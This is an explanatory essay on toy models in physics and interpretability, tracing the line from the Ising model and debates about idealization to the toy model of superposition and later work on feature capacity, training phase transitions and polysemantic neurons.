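# Toy Models and Synthetic Data in Interpretability: What Carried Over to Large Language Models

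## What is a toy model, and why do physicists trust one?

A toy model is a system that a scientist builds to be simple enough to understand completely. It leaves out most of what the scientist knows about the real system and keeps a few ingredients, in the hope that they are enough to produce the behaviour of interest. Physicists have long used toy models, and the practice has more recently spread to interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained system.

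A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, computes with billions of numbers that no person chose, and researchers have no way to look up what those numbers mean. Interpretability researchers therefore train very small systems, or train ordinary ones on invented data, so that they know the right answer beforehand. Their findings may hold in a real language model or may be by-products of the simplifications. Physicists faced the same doubt about a very simple, century-old model of a magnet, and they can explain fairly precisely why it works.

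### A magnet made of plus and minus signs

Iron loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. In 1920 the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed a model of such materials, and his student Ernst Ising solved the simplest case in a thesis published in 1925. *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) stresses the model's two basic ingredients: each elementary magnet has only two states, and it interacts only with its neighbours.

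To write it down, put a "spin" σ on every point of a regular grid and let each spin equal +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − μH Σ σᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all spins. J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours, H is a magnetic field applied from outside, and μ is the strength of each little magnet. Two neighbours that agree contribute −J and two that disagree contribute +J, so every disagreement costs 2J. Each arrangement then has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At low temperatures the cheap arrangements dominate. At high temperatures all arrangements become almost equally likely, and the spins point at random. The average of the spins is the magnetization.

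The Ising model leaves out nearly everything else about iron. Real spins can point in more than two directions, and the force that aligns them comes from quantum mechanics. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) points out that a proper treatment of a real ferromagnet needs the band theory of solids, and that the Ising model bypasses this difficult theory of electrons in crystals.

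Ising's own result was a disappointment. For spins along a line, with h = μH/kT and K = J/kT, the magnetization per spin comes to

m = sinh h / √(sinh² h + e^(−4K))

When the field is zero, m is zero at any temperature above absolute zero, so the line never becomes a magnet by itself. This happens because a single break between a stretch of pluses and a stretch of minuses raises the energy by 2J, however many spins lie beyond it, and a long line has so many places for a break that some always occur.

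Ising wrongly argued that a three-dimensional grid would not order either. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls showed that even a two-dimensional grid orders at low temperatures. Flipping a patch of spins in a plane takes energy in proportion to the length of the patch's border. A border of length L multiplies the probability by e^(−2JL/kT), while the number of possible border shapes grows at most about threefold with each added step. At a low enough temperature, the probability falls faster with length than the number of shapes grows, so large flipped patches are rare and most of the grid keeps one sign. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the exact critical temperature of the square grid in 1941 (about 2.27 J/k), and Lars Onsager published the full solution without a magnetic field in 1944. In 1952 C. N. Yang showed that, near the critical temperature, the magnetization falls to zero in proportion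 to the distance from that temperature raised to the power 1/8. Pierre Weiss's older theory, in which each spin feels only the average of all the others, gives an exponent of 1/2.

A phase diagram shows which kind of behaviour to expect from the model at each temperature and applied field. In Kadanoff's version, the horizontal axis is temperature and the vertical axis is the field. A heavy line runs along zero field from the cold end to the critical temperature. When the field crosses this line from slightly positive to slightly negative, the magnetization jumps from one sign to the other. The jump shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at the end of the line, the critical point. At higher temperatures, the magnetization passes smoothly through zero. Interpretability researchers have borrowed phase diagrams for their own toy models.

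That sharp line also depends on treating the grid as infinite. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, and a finite sum of exponentials changes smoothly, so strictly only an infinite magnet has a phase transition. Physicists took a while to settle this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree on whether the theory could produce a sharp transition at all, and Kramers, who was chairing, put the question to a vote. In a magnet of ordinary size, the change is so steep that it looks sudden to a casual observer, so the infinite grid gives very nearly the right answer even though no real magnet is infinite.

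### Why a caricature can be right

Physicists trust a toy model partly because of the kind of question they use it to answer. They don't need Ising's grid to describe a particular lump of iron. Kadanoff's example of a suitable question is "in what situations might it be possible to have a phase transition?" He argues that the simplest model that shows a transition is the best one to study for this purpose, because extra detail would only get in the way.

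The other part is the surprising empirical finding that very different systems behave alike near their critical points, which physicists call universality. In the late 1920s and the 1930s, several researchers wrote down models of how two kinds of atom arrange themselves in an alloy, and of how a gas settles on a solid surface. Peierls recognised that these models were equivalent to Ising's model of magnetism, with the kind of atom at each site replacing the direction of the spin. Ising was unaware of this work. According to *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model* (2026), he learned only after emigrating to the United States in 1947 that a model bore his name. In 1991, de Oliveira tested universality further by studying a system that never settles into thermal equilibrium but keeps the two ingredients. It also had an ordered state and the same critical exponents (the powers, like Yang's 1/8,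 that govern behaviour near the transition).

Some details still matter under universality, especially the number of dimensions. Ising solved his one-dimensional toy model correctly, but he was wrong to extend the result to three-dimensional solids, because the model was too simple.

Philosophers of science call the deliberate use of falsehoods in such models idealization. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes it as the intentional introduction of distortion into theories, and adds that the field had not agreed on what justifies it. One justification comes from Ernan McMullin's account of "Galilean" idealization. As Rice reports it in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, a scientist may simplify to make a calculation tractable as long as later science can, at least in principle, replace the false assumption. For example, a textbook calculation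 of the Earth's orbit may include only the Sun and the Earth. Physicists know from Newton's mechanics exactly how to add the other planets, and the predictions improve when they do.

The Ising model is justified differently. It is a minimal model, one that keeps only the ingredients thought necessary for a phenomenon and is never made realistic. Its defence has to be that the missing details make no difference to that phenomenon. In practice the two justifications overlap. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) use examples from physics to argue that researchers can check an idealization without fully reversing it, and that philosophers have set the standard for such checks too high.

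Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, point to a procedure called renormalization as a way to show that details make no difference. In a grid of spins, for example, a physicist replaces each small block with a single spin that stands for the block's average, works out which model describes the coarser grid, and repeats the process. Each round removes details that matter only inside the blocks. If two different systems arrive at the same final description, they belong to the same universality class and will look alike at large scales. On this view, a minimal model explains the behavior of real systems because there is an account of why the details that separate it from them are irrelevant, not just because it shares some of their features.

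The main example is a model of a fluid called a lattice gas automaton, in which particles move across a hexagonal grid according to simple update rules. The particles in a real liquid don't move this way, but when averaged over many particles, the model's flow through a pipe has the same curved profile as a real liquid's, fastest in the middle. The features that remain after averaging are locality, conservation and symmetry.

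In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) objects that this account doesn't show why the lattice gas explains the real fluid and not the reverse, since both belong to the same class. He adds that ending up at the same final description is itself a feature the two systems share, so the new account reduces to the one it was meant to replace. In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna (2021) answers the objection about direction by arguing that what needs explaining is a pattern found across many fluids. On this view, the renormalization argument explains the pattern, and the lattice gas is just one more member of the class.

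That seems a fair answer to the first objection, but the second is harder to answer, since much of the explanation still depends on the shared features. McKenna also makes a point that is more useful to anyone who wants to use a toy model, which is that without the argument for irrelevance, a match between a caricature and a real fluid might be a mathematical coincidence, and nobody would know how far to rely on it.

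### How things are, and how they could be

Many toy models come with no such argument. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue that what a scientist learns from these models depends on whether they are based on a well-confirmed theory.

The Sun-and-Earth model is based on Newtonian mechanics. Physicists can use the theory to work out what the model omits and how much the omission matters, so they can learn from the model how the Earth actually moves. Reutlinger and colleagues call such a model "embedded" and say that it can give "how-actually" understanding. They also count the Ising model as embedded.

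Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation has no such backing. Schelling scattered two kinds of agent at random over a grid, and each agent moved to a nearby empty spot if fewer than roughly 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After a few rounds the grid separates into blocks, although the agents would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood. The model leaves out income and education, and it assumes that everyone can move at will. It refutes the claim that segregation requires strongly racist attitudes, but it does not establish that Chicago became segregated in this way, because neither the model nor the evidence shows whether Schelling picked out the causes that operated there. The model provides "how-possibly" understanding, which means it shows that a mechanism could produce the result.

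A toy model is meant to be simple enough to hold in your head, and adding realism can make that impossible. Reutlinger and colleagues cite a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, built on demographic records. It is much closer to the facts than Schelling's grid, but too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole.

### From magnets to neural networks

Explaining how toy models are used in AI requires some vocabulary. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors in the output. The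 numbers that the neurons produce for a particular input are the network's activations. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually the next word or fragment of a word.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French. Most work on toy models assumes linear representation, meaning that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the network represents the feature by adding some amount of that direction. If a network had only two activations, "French" might be the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" the direction (0, 1), and a French contract would produce something like (1, 1). Real networks are far less tidy, partly because they seem to represent more features than they have neurons. That problem led to the toy model of superposition.

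A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to recover the directions. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which it also learns during training. Researchers hope that each direction on the list matches one feature, but this is hard to check in a real language model because nobody has the true list of features.

Synthetic data gets around this. The experimenter generates the data from known features or rules, and can check any answer against this ground truth. In a simple example from the essay *the pea the mouse and the llm*, the experimenter trains a small network to compute a Boolean formula (a combination of ANDs, ORs and NOTs), then looks inside to see whether the network has rebuilt the parts of the formula or learned a shortcut.

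Statistical physicists have studied learning this way for decades, using teacher-student models. A "teacher" network with fixed weights labels a set of inputs, and a "student" network trains on the labels. The experimenter knows the teacher's weights, and so can measure exactly how much of the teacher the student has recovered. In suitable cases a few summary numbers describe the whole course of training, much as the magnetization summarises a grid of spins. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment from earlier work that used a teacher with 3 neurons and a student with 200. When the experimenters scaled the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When they scaled it by 30, the weights hardly moved, but the error still fell. Because the experimenters knew the teacher,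 they could see plainly that a network can fit its data without its neurons coming to resemble whatever produced the data.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues counted solvable settings of this kind among five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They list the Ising model and the hydrogen atom as counterparts in physics. The other four signs are informative limits (such as infinitely wide networks), simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across different systems.

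Their leading example is the deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinearity in every layer and so becomes a chain of multiplications, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute anything the whole chain can, but the chain's training is still interesting because the weights multiply one another. Under certain assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the equations of training have an exact solution in which the network learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks often do something similar, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

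Another solvable model replaces a network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, which lets researchers predict its errors accurately. But this approximation does not learn new features, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Simon and colleagues say that each nonlinear toy model captures part of the behaviour, and that no common framework yet joins these models.

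Toy models of neural networks therefore fall somewhere between the Earth's orbit and Schelling's grid. The basic equations are known. As Simon and colleagues note, the training rule is explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and activation. Physicists studying magnets never had such complete access to their systems. But there is still no general account of which details matter in a neural network. The training data are especially difficult, since no one has found a simple description of natural text. Until that changes, it is safer to treat a result from a toy network as showing how a real one could work, and to look for separate evidence that it does.

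The data deserve this attention for another reason, which the physicist Ziming Liu sets out in a post from February 2026, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* In physics the phenomena are given, and only the model is up to the scientist. In AI the experimenter can choose both. Liu therefore splits "model" into network and data, each of which can be simple or complex:

| | Simple network | Complex network |
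|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Much of machine-learning theory, where proofs need strong assumptions about both | Carefully controlled tasks given to realistic language models |
| **Complex data** | The traditional scientific approach: a simple model proposed for complicated observations | Mainstream modern AI |

Liu calls a setup a toy model if the network, the data, or both are simplified. Which to simplify depends on the purpose. Researchers simplify both when they want formulas for how a mechanism emerges, but keep a realistic network and simplify only the task when they want to know what language models can do. A simple network trained on complicated data can test whether the data have a particular structure. For example, if a network with a built-in symmetry fits the data well, the data probably share that symmetry.

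A tiny network trained on invented data can mislead because the network is too small, the data are too clean, or both. If a realistic network trained on invented data misleads, the cause is more likely to be the data. Liu repeats the common complaint that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons, and recommends closing the gap one change at a time.

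## How does the toy model of superposition work?

Interpretability would be easier if every neuron in a network responded to one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves at a particular angle or to a dog's snout. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and in language models neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it has a single meaning and polysemantic if it has several unrelated ones.

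One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents features as overlapping directions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. This seldom does much harm if features are rarely active.

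Several researchers had suggested this idea before anyone had clearly shown it happening in a neural network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show it in a network small enough to understand completely.

### The model

Each input is a synthetic list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number represents one feature. A feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. Its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when it is active and is zero otherwise. The paper reports sparsity as 1 − p, so "90% sparsity" means p = 0.1. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, which sets how much errors on that feature add to the loss.

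These choices represent three things Elhage and colleagues believe about real data: most features are rare (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King), there are far more useful features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column, Wᵢ, for each feature. The column is that feature's direction in the m-dimensional hidden space. Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side, so the network reads a feature out along the direction it used to write it in. The list b, called the bias, adds a constant to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error weighted by importance:

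L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Multiplying out the two steps shows where interference enters. The output for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature itself, scaled by the squared length of its column. The sum is interference, and each part depends on how much another feature's direction overlaps with this one. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so they don't interfere.

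In one demonstration, the network was trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, no matter how sparse the data was.

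### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand and explains much of this. It has two features, one hidden dimension and no bias. The features have importances 1 and I, where I is at most 1, and W consists of two numbers. An active feature has an average squared value of 1/3.

One option is to drop the second feature, with W = (1, 0). The first feature comes back perfectly. The second output is always zero, so the network misses that feature whenever it is active, at an average cost of

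I × p × 1/3 = Ip/3

Another option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, it comes back perfectly, and the ReLU turns the negative reading for the other one into zero. Errors occur only when both are active. Suppose x₁ is the larger. The first output is then x₁ − x₂, which is too low by x₂. The second output is zero, which is also too low by x₂. So both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform random numbers has an average square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the average cost is

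p²(1 + I)/6

Sharing the dimension is cheaper than dropping the second feature when p²(1 + I)/6 is less than Ip/3, which simplifies to

p < 2I/(1 + I)

For two equally important features the threshold is 1, so sharing beats dropping at any sparsity. At p = 0.05, the loss from sharing is one twentieth of the loss from dropping. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 2/11, or about 0.18. Sharing then adds error to the important feature in order to represent a minor one, which reduces the total loss only if the two are rarely active together.

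The ReLU is essential. Without it, the outputs for W = (1, −1) would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so each would be wrong by the value of the other feature, even when only one feature was active. The loss would be p(1 + I)/3, which is always more than Ip/3. With the ReLU, the network makes a mistake only when both features are active, which is rare, so its loss is proportional to p² instead of p.

Other weights are also possible. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, worked out the exact expected loss for every pair of weights, and Elhage and colleagues published his comment alongside their paper. He found that when both features are common and important, the best weights are close to 1/√2 each, with the same sign. He called this the "confused feature" regime. Both outputs are then approximately (x₁ + x₂)/2, because the network stores only the sum of the two features and splits it evenly, without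 recording how much each feature contributed.

For I = 1, each output is wrong by half the difference between x₁ and x₂, and the average cost comes to

p/3 − p²/4

This is less than the p²/3 that opposite directions cost whenever p is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. The costs compare as follows:

| p | Drop one (I = 1) | Opposite (I = 1) | Aligned (I = 1) | Drop the minor one (I = 0.1) | Opposite (I = 0.1) |
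|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0167 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 | 0.0167 | 0.0458 |
| 0.8 | 0.2667 | 0.2133 | 0.1067 | 0.0267 | 0.1173 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 | 0.0333 | 0.1833 |

McGrath also noticed that the best weights often only roughly match the simple candidates. For instance, if the two opposite weights can go slightly beyond 1 and −1, the crossover moves from 0.57 to about 0.58.

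The confused regime arises partly because the model has no bias. With a bias, a network that drops the second feature can always output that feature's average value, p/2. For I = 1, the resulting loss is exactly p/3 − p²/4, the same as with aligned weights, so this small change to the set-up removes the advantage that aligned weights have over dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised aligned weights could be a solution for uncorrelated features.

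### Reading the phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for this two-feature case. One axis shows the importance of the second feature relative to the first, from 0.1 to 10, and the other shows how often features are active, from always to 1% of the time. The colour at each point shows whether the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. They made one version from the formulas for the three candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and another by training ten networks at every point, discarding the worst and averaging the rest.

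The worked example gives the boundaries of the first version. If the second feature is less important than the first (I < 1), the line between ignoring it and sharing the dimension is p = 2I/(1 + I). If it is more important (I > 1), the network would drop the first feature instead, with a loss of p/3, and the line is p = 2/(1 + I). The two lines meet at a peak of p = 1 when I = 1, and fall to p = 2/11 at importances of 0.1 and 10. Superposition occurs below these lines, where features are sparse. Above them, the network ignores the second feature if I < 1 and dedicates the dimension to it if I > 1.

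Crossing a boundary changes the best weights abruptly, for example from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump, but its slope does. At the boundary for a less important second feature, the loss from dropping it rises with p at a rate of I/3, while the loss from sharing rises at 2I/3. Physicists call such a kink a first-order transition. The sharp transition in a magnet requires an infinite system, but this one doesn't, because the best weights are whichever of a few separate options gives the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues say they use "phase change" loosely, to mean a discontinuous change.

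The diagram from trained networks looks much the same but blurs near the point where the three regions meet. McGrath's calculation shows why. The true best weights change smoothly from ignoring a feature to storing it in the opposite direction, passing through values that the three candidates leave out. But the switch from opposite to aligned weights appears to be sudden.

A second diagram shows three features in two dimensions, with importances of 1, 1 and I. By the same arithmetic, two features that share a dimension add a loss of p² times the sum of their importances, divided by 6, so the loss is lowest when the two least important features share. The third feature therefore shares a dimension or is not represented when I is below 1, and gets its own dimension when I is above 1.

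### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, there are many ways for them to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity. As features became rarer, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range, rather than falling smoothly as they had expected.

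To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the column Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including feature i itself, extends along the same direction. A feature with a direction to itself has a dimensionality of 1, and the measure falls as others crowd in.

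For evenly spread directions of length 1, the numerator is 1, and the denominator needs only the angles between them:

| Arrangement | Dot products with the other features | Denominator | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair (2 features, 1 dimension) | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle (3 features, 2 dimensions) | −1/2, twice | 1 + 2/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron (4 features, 3 dimensions) | −1/3, three times | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
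| Pentagon (5 features, 2 dimensions) | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In each case, a feature's dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained why in another comment on the paper. If the features' directions are well spread out, the denominator is the same in every direction, and the dimensionalities must add up to the number of dimensions in use.

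Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature in their trained networks. The points clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features arranged as a twisted cube in three dimensions. So the networks had divided their 30 dimensions into small groups, each holding a few features in a regular shape. Features in different groups were perpendicular, so they did not interfere.

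For example, one good way to spread five points over a sphere is to put three in a triangle around the equator and one at each pole. Features in this arrangement clustered at 2/3 and 1/2 of a dimension each, rather than the 3/5 that an even split of three dimensions among five features would give. This is because the triangle's three features share two dimensions, while the opposite pair shares the third, at right angles to the triangle.

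The worked example suggests that opposite pairs are so common because a negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is active, since the ReLU removes it, while a positive overlap causes an error every time. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. Storing more than two features per dimension therefore requires some positive overlap. In a pentagon, an active feature with a value of 1 adds 0.309 to the reading for each of its two neighbours. The trained networks offset this with slightly negative biases, which cut off small false readings, and slightly longer columns, which restore the strength of true ones.

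When features are very sparse and equally important, the network effectively spreads points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. This is similar to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves.

Small differences between features distort the shapes. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon with p = 0.05 and changed how often one of the five features was active. When it was active more often, the others moved away from it, and when it was active less often, they moved toward it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it, and the other four features formed two opposite pairs.

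### Features that occur together

The toy model assumes that features are active independently of each other, which is doubtful for real data. A picture with fur probably also contains ears, for example. The two-feature example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose two equally important features are always active at the same time, although their values still vary separately. Storing them in opposite directions then gives a loss of p/3, the same as dropping one, because they interfere whenever they are active. Storing them in the same direction gives a loss of only p/12. If the features are never active together, storing them in opposite directions gives no loss.

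Elhage and colleagues also trained larger networks, with two dimensions and two pairs of features. When the members of each pair always occurred together, the network stored them at right angles. When they never occurred together, it stored them in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs, there was not enough room in two dimensions to store the features at right angles, so the network placed the members of each pair side by side around a hexagon.

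In a larger test, the network stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Features within each set were nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap was between the sets. If real networks do the same, a researcher who studies a narrow range of inputs might be able to ignore superposition, because the features active at any one time would hardly interfere. Elhage and colleagues add that this would not be enough for claims about safety, which have to hold across all inputs.

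Correlated features can also merge. In the hexagon experiment, the network kept all six features separate when p was below about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.15, it merged one pair into a single direction, which recorded only the two features' combined strength. It merged a second pair at about 0.15 to 0.2, and all three pairs between 0.25 and 0.5. With even denser data, the result was equivalent to principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. McGrath's confused features are a mild case of this merging, since independent features that are each active most of the time are usually active together.

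This complicates the idea of a ground truth, because a network that merges the six features the experimenter put into the data contains only three.

### How far the authors trusted it

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the core results, so a programming error did not produce them. But Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons and perhaps a link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network). They were much less sure about the geometry and the behaviour during training. They thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and had a good chance of being at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

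The evidence from real networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" was indirect. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in the later layers, which respond to more complicated and presumably rarer things. In language models, the first layer of neurons is often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because these neurons distinguish very specific cases, such as "die" in English and "die" in German. Both observations fit a model in which sparse features share space. But they come from experience with polysemantic neurons, which the model was built to explain, so they are a weak test of it. The paper's open questions include how realistic the model is and whether superposition would disappear in a large enough network.

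### Changing the assumptions

Until someone measures the same thing in a real network, changing the toy model is a useful way to check which results hold up. Even the distribution of feature values matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two features that are each either fully on, with probability p, or off. Dropping one feature gives a loss of p, while storing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of 2p², so sharing a dimension is better only when p is below 1/2. The threshold was 1 when values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is lower here because two features at full strength cancel completely when both are on, and the network can recover neither.

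A larger change comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Their network doesn't have to recover its inputs. It has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The features now take both positive and negative values, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

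The advantage of this model is that it has an exact solution. Scherlis and colleagues describe it in terms of each feature's capacity, C, which is the same quantity as feature dimensionality. The total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so training has to divide a fixed budget. The solution depends on the kurtosis of the features, k, which for these features is the average of x⁴. It is 3 for the bell curve and higher for data that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The benefit of giving a feature slightly more capacity is proportional to the square of

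(k − 1)v / ((k − 3)C + 2)

If the kurtosis k is greater than 3, the marginal benefit of capacity falls as C grows. The first bit of capacity given to a feature is then the most valuable, so the best policy is to spread capacity over many features. If k is less than 3, the marginal benefit grows with C, and it is best to give some features a full dimension and the rest nothing. Superposition therefore doesn't occur when k is below 3, and at exactly 3 it can only tie with the policy that avoids it.

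Above the threshold, a feature's importance, v, determines whether it shares a dimension. The size of the budget sets a cut-off, t. Features with v above t get a dimension to themselves, those with v below 2t/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then k = 9/(5p), and superposition requires p to be below 0.6. The features that share differ in importance by a factor of at most 1.3 at p = 0.5 and at most 17.5 at p = 0.05.

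The three possible outcomes for a feature and the role of sparsity therefore carry over to this model, but the shapes do not. Scherlis and colleagues found that all the features that share dimensions in their model belong to one large group. Their capacities vary smoothly from 0 to 1, without clusters at 1/2 or 2/3, and they don't form small separate polygons. Scherlis and colleagues trace the difference to the training objective. One large group allows any division of capacity but ties the length of each column to its share. Small groups allow fewer divisions but leave the lengths freer, which helps only in the original model.

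Features are easier to interpret when they come in small groups, because a researcher can choose axes that each mix only two or three features, whereas in one large group every neuron mixes many.

Scherlis and colleagues' phase diagram also looks more like a magnet's than the original does. At low kurtosis, a feature jumps from being ignored to having its own dimension as its importance rises past that of the others. This line of sudden changes ends at a critical point, where kurtosis is 3 and all features are equally important, and beyond it the change is gradual. They point out the resemblance but say it is unclear whether anything corresponds to critical exponents, the numbers that very different physical systems share. The resemblance therefore doesn't provide the argument that lets physicists ignore the details of a magnet.

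### Shapes that change during training

The results so far describe the best solution, or the one a network reaches at the end of training. Elhage and colleagues also saw features jump from one dimensionality to another during training as the loss dropped suddenly. McGrath suggested that the loss often has more than one low point and that the network moves between them.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied these jumps in a model with two hidden dimensions. They simplified the data further by making exactly one feature active at a time, which gave them a formula for the loss. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has zero slope and training can linger.

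They then asked which polygon a Bayesian learner would favour. Such a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss in that region and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. A solution counts as simpler if many of its weights can vary without affecting the loss. For six features, a pentagon that leaves one feature out has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5, because it pins down three more numbers (two weights and a bias), each of which adds one half. With few examples, the simpler pentagon can win. As n grows, nL grows faster than log n, and the learner switches to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the main switch predicted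 by the theory takes place.

Ordinary training followed a similar course, although it is not Bayesian. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated complexity rose at each one. Chen and colleagues propose that a Bayesian transition underlies each step. Their experiments support this idea but do not prove it, and the exact values come from a network with only two hidden dimensions.

The shape that a researcher finds can depend on how often features coincide, when training stops, and luck. Elhage and colleagues had noted that their networks would not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. In the simplified data of Chen and colleagues, no two features are ever active together, so the features are not independent, and a hexagon fits better than a pentagon. Networks with two hidden dimensions were also so hard to train that Elhage and colleagues had to fit each one several times and keep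 the best.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of space

The basic model was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but its hidden layer has no neurons in the usual sense. The model applies no nonlinearity to h, so rotating all the columns of W together leaves every output unchanged, and no axis of the hidden space is special.

Elhage and colleagues built a second version with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, which makes the individual neurons matter. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the data were dense. As the data became sparser, more neurons represented several features each, and at some settings the network contained both kinds of neuron. But the hidden ReLU did nothing useful for the task, and the network learned to bypass it where possible. Elhage and colleagues got a cleaner result from a third network, which had to compute absolute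 values and so needed the ReLU.

In all these models, neurons become polysemantic because there are too few of them to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes how polysemanticity can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance both begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen this overlap, for instance under regularization (a penalty that favours small or sparse values) or when there is noise in the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity.

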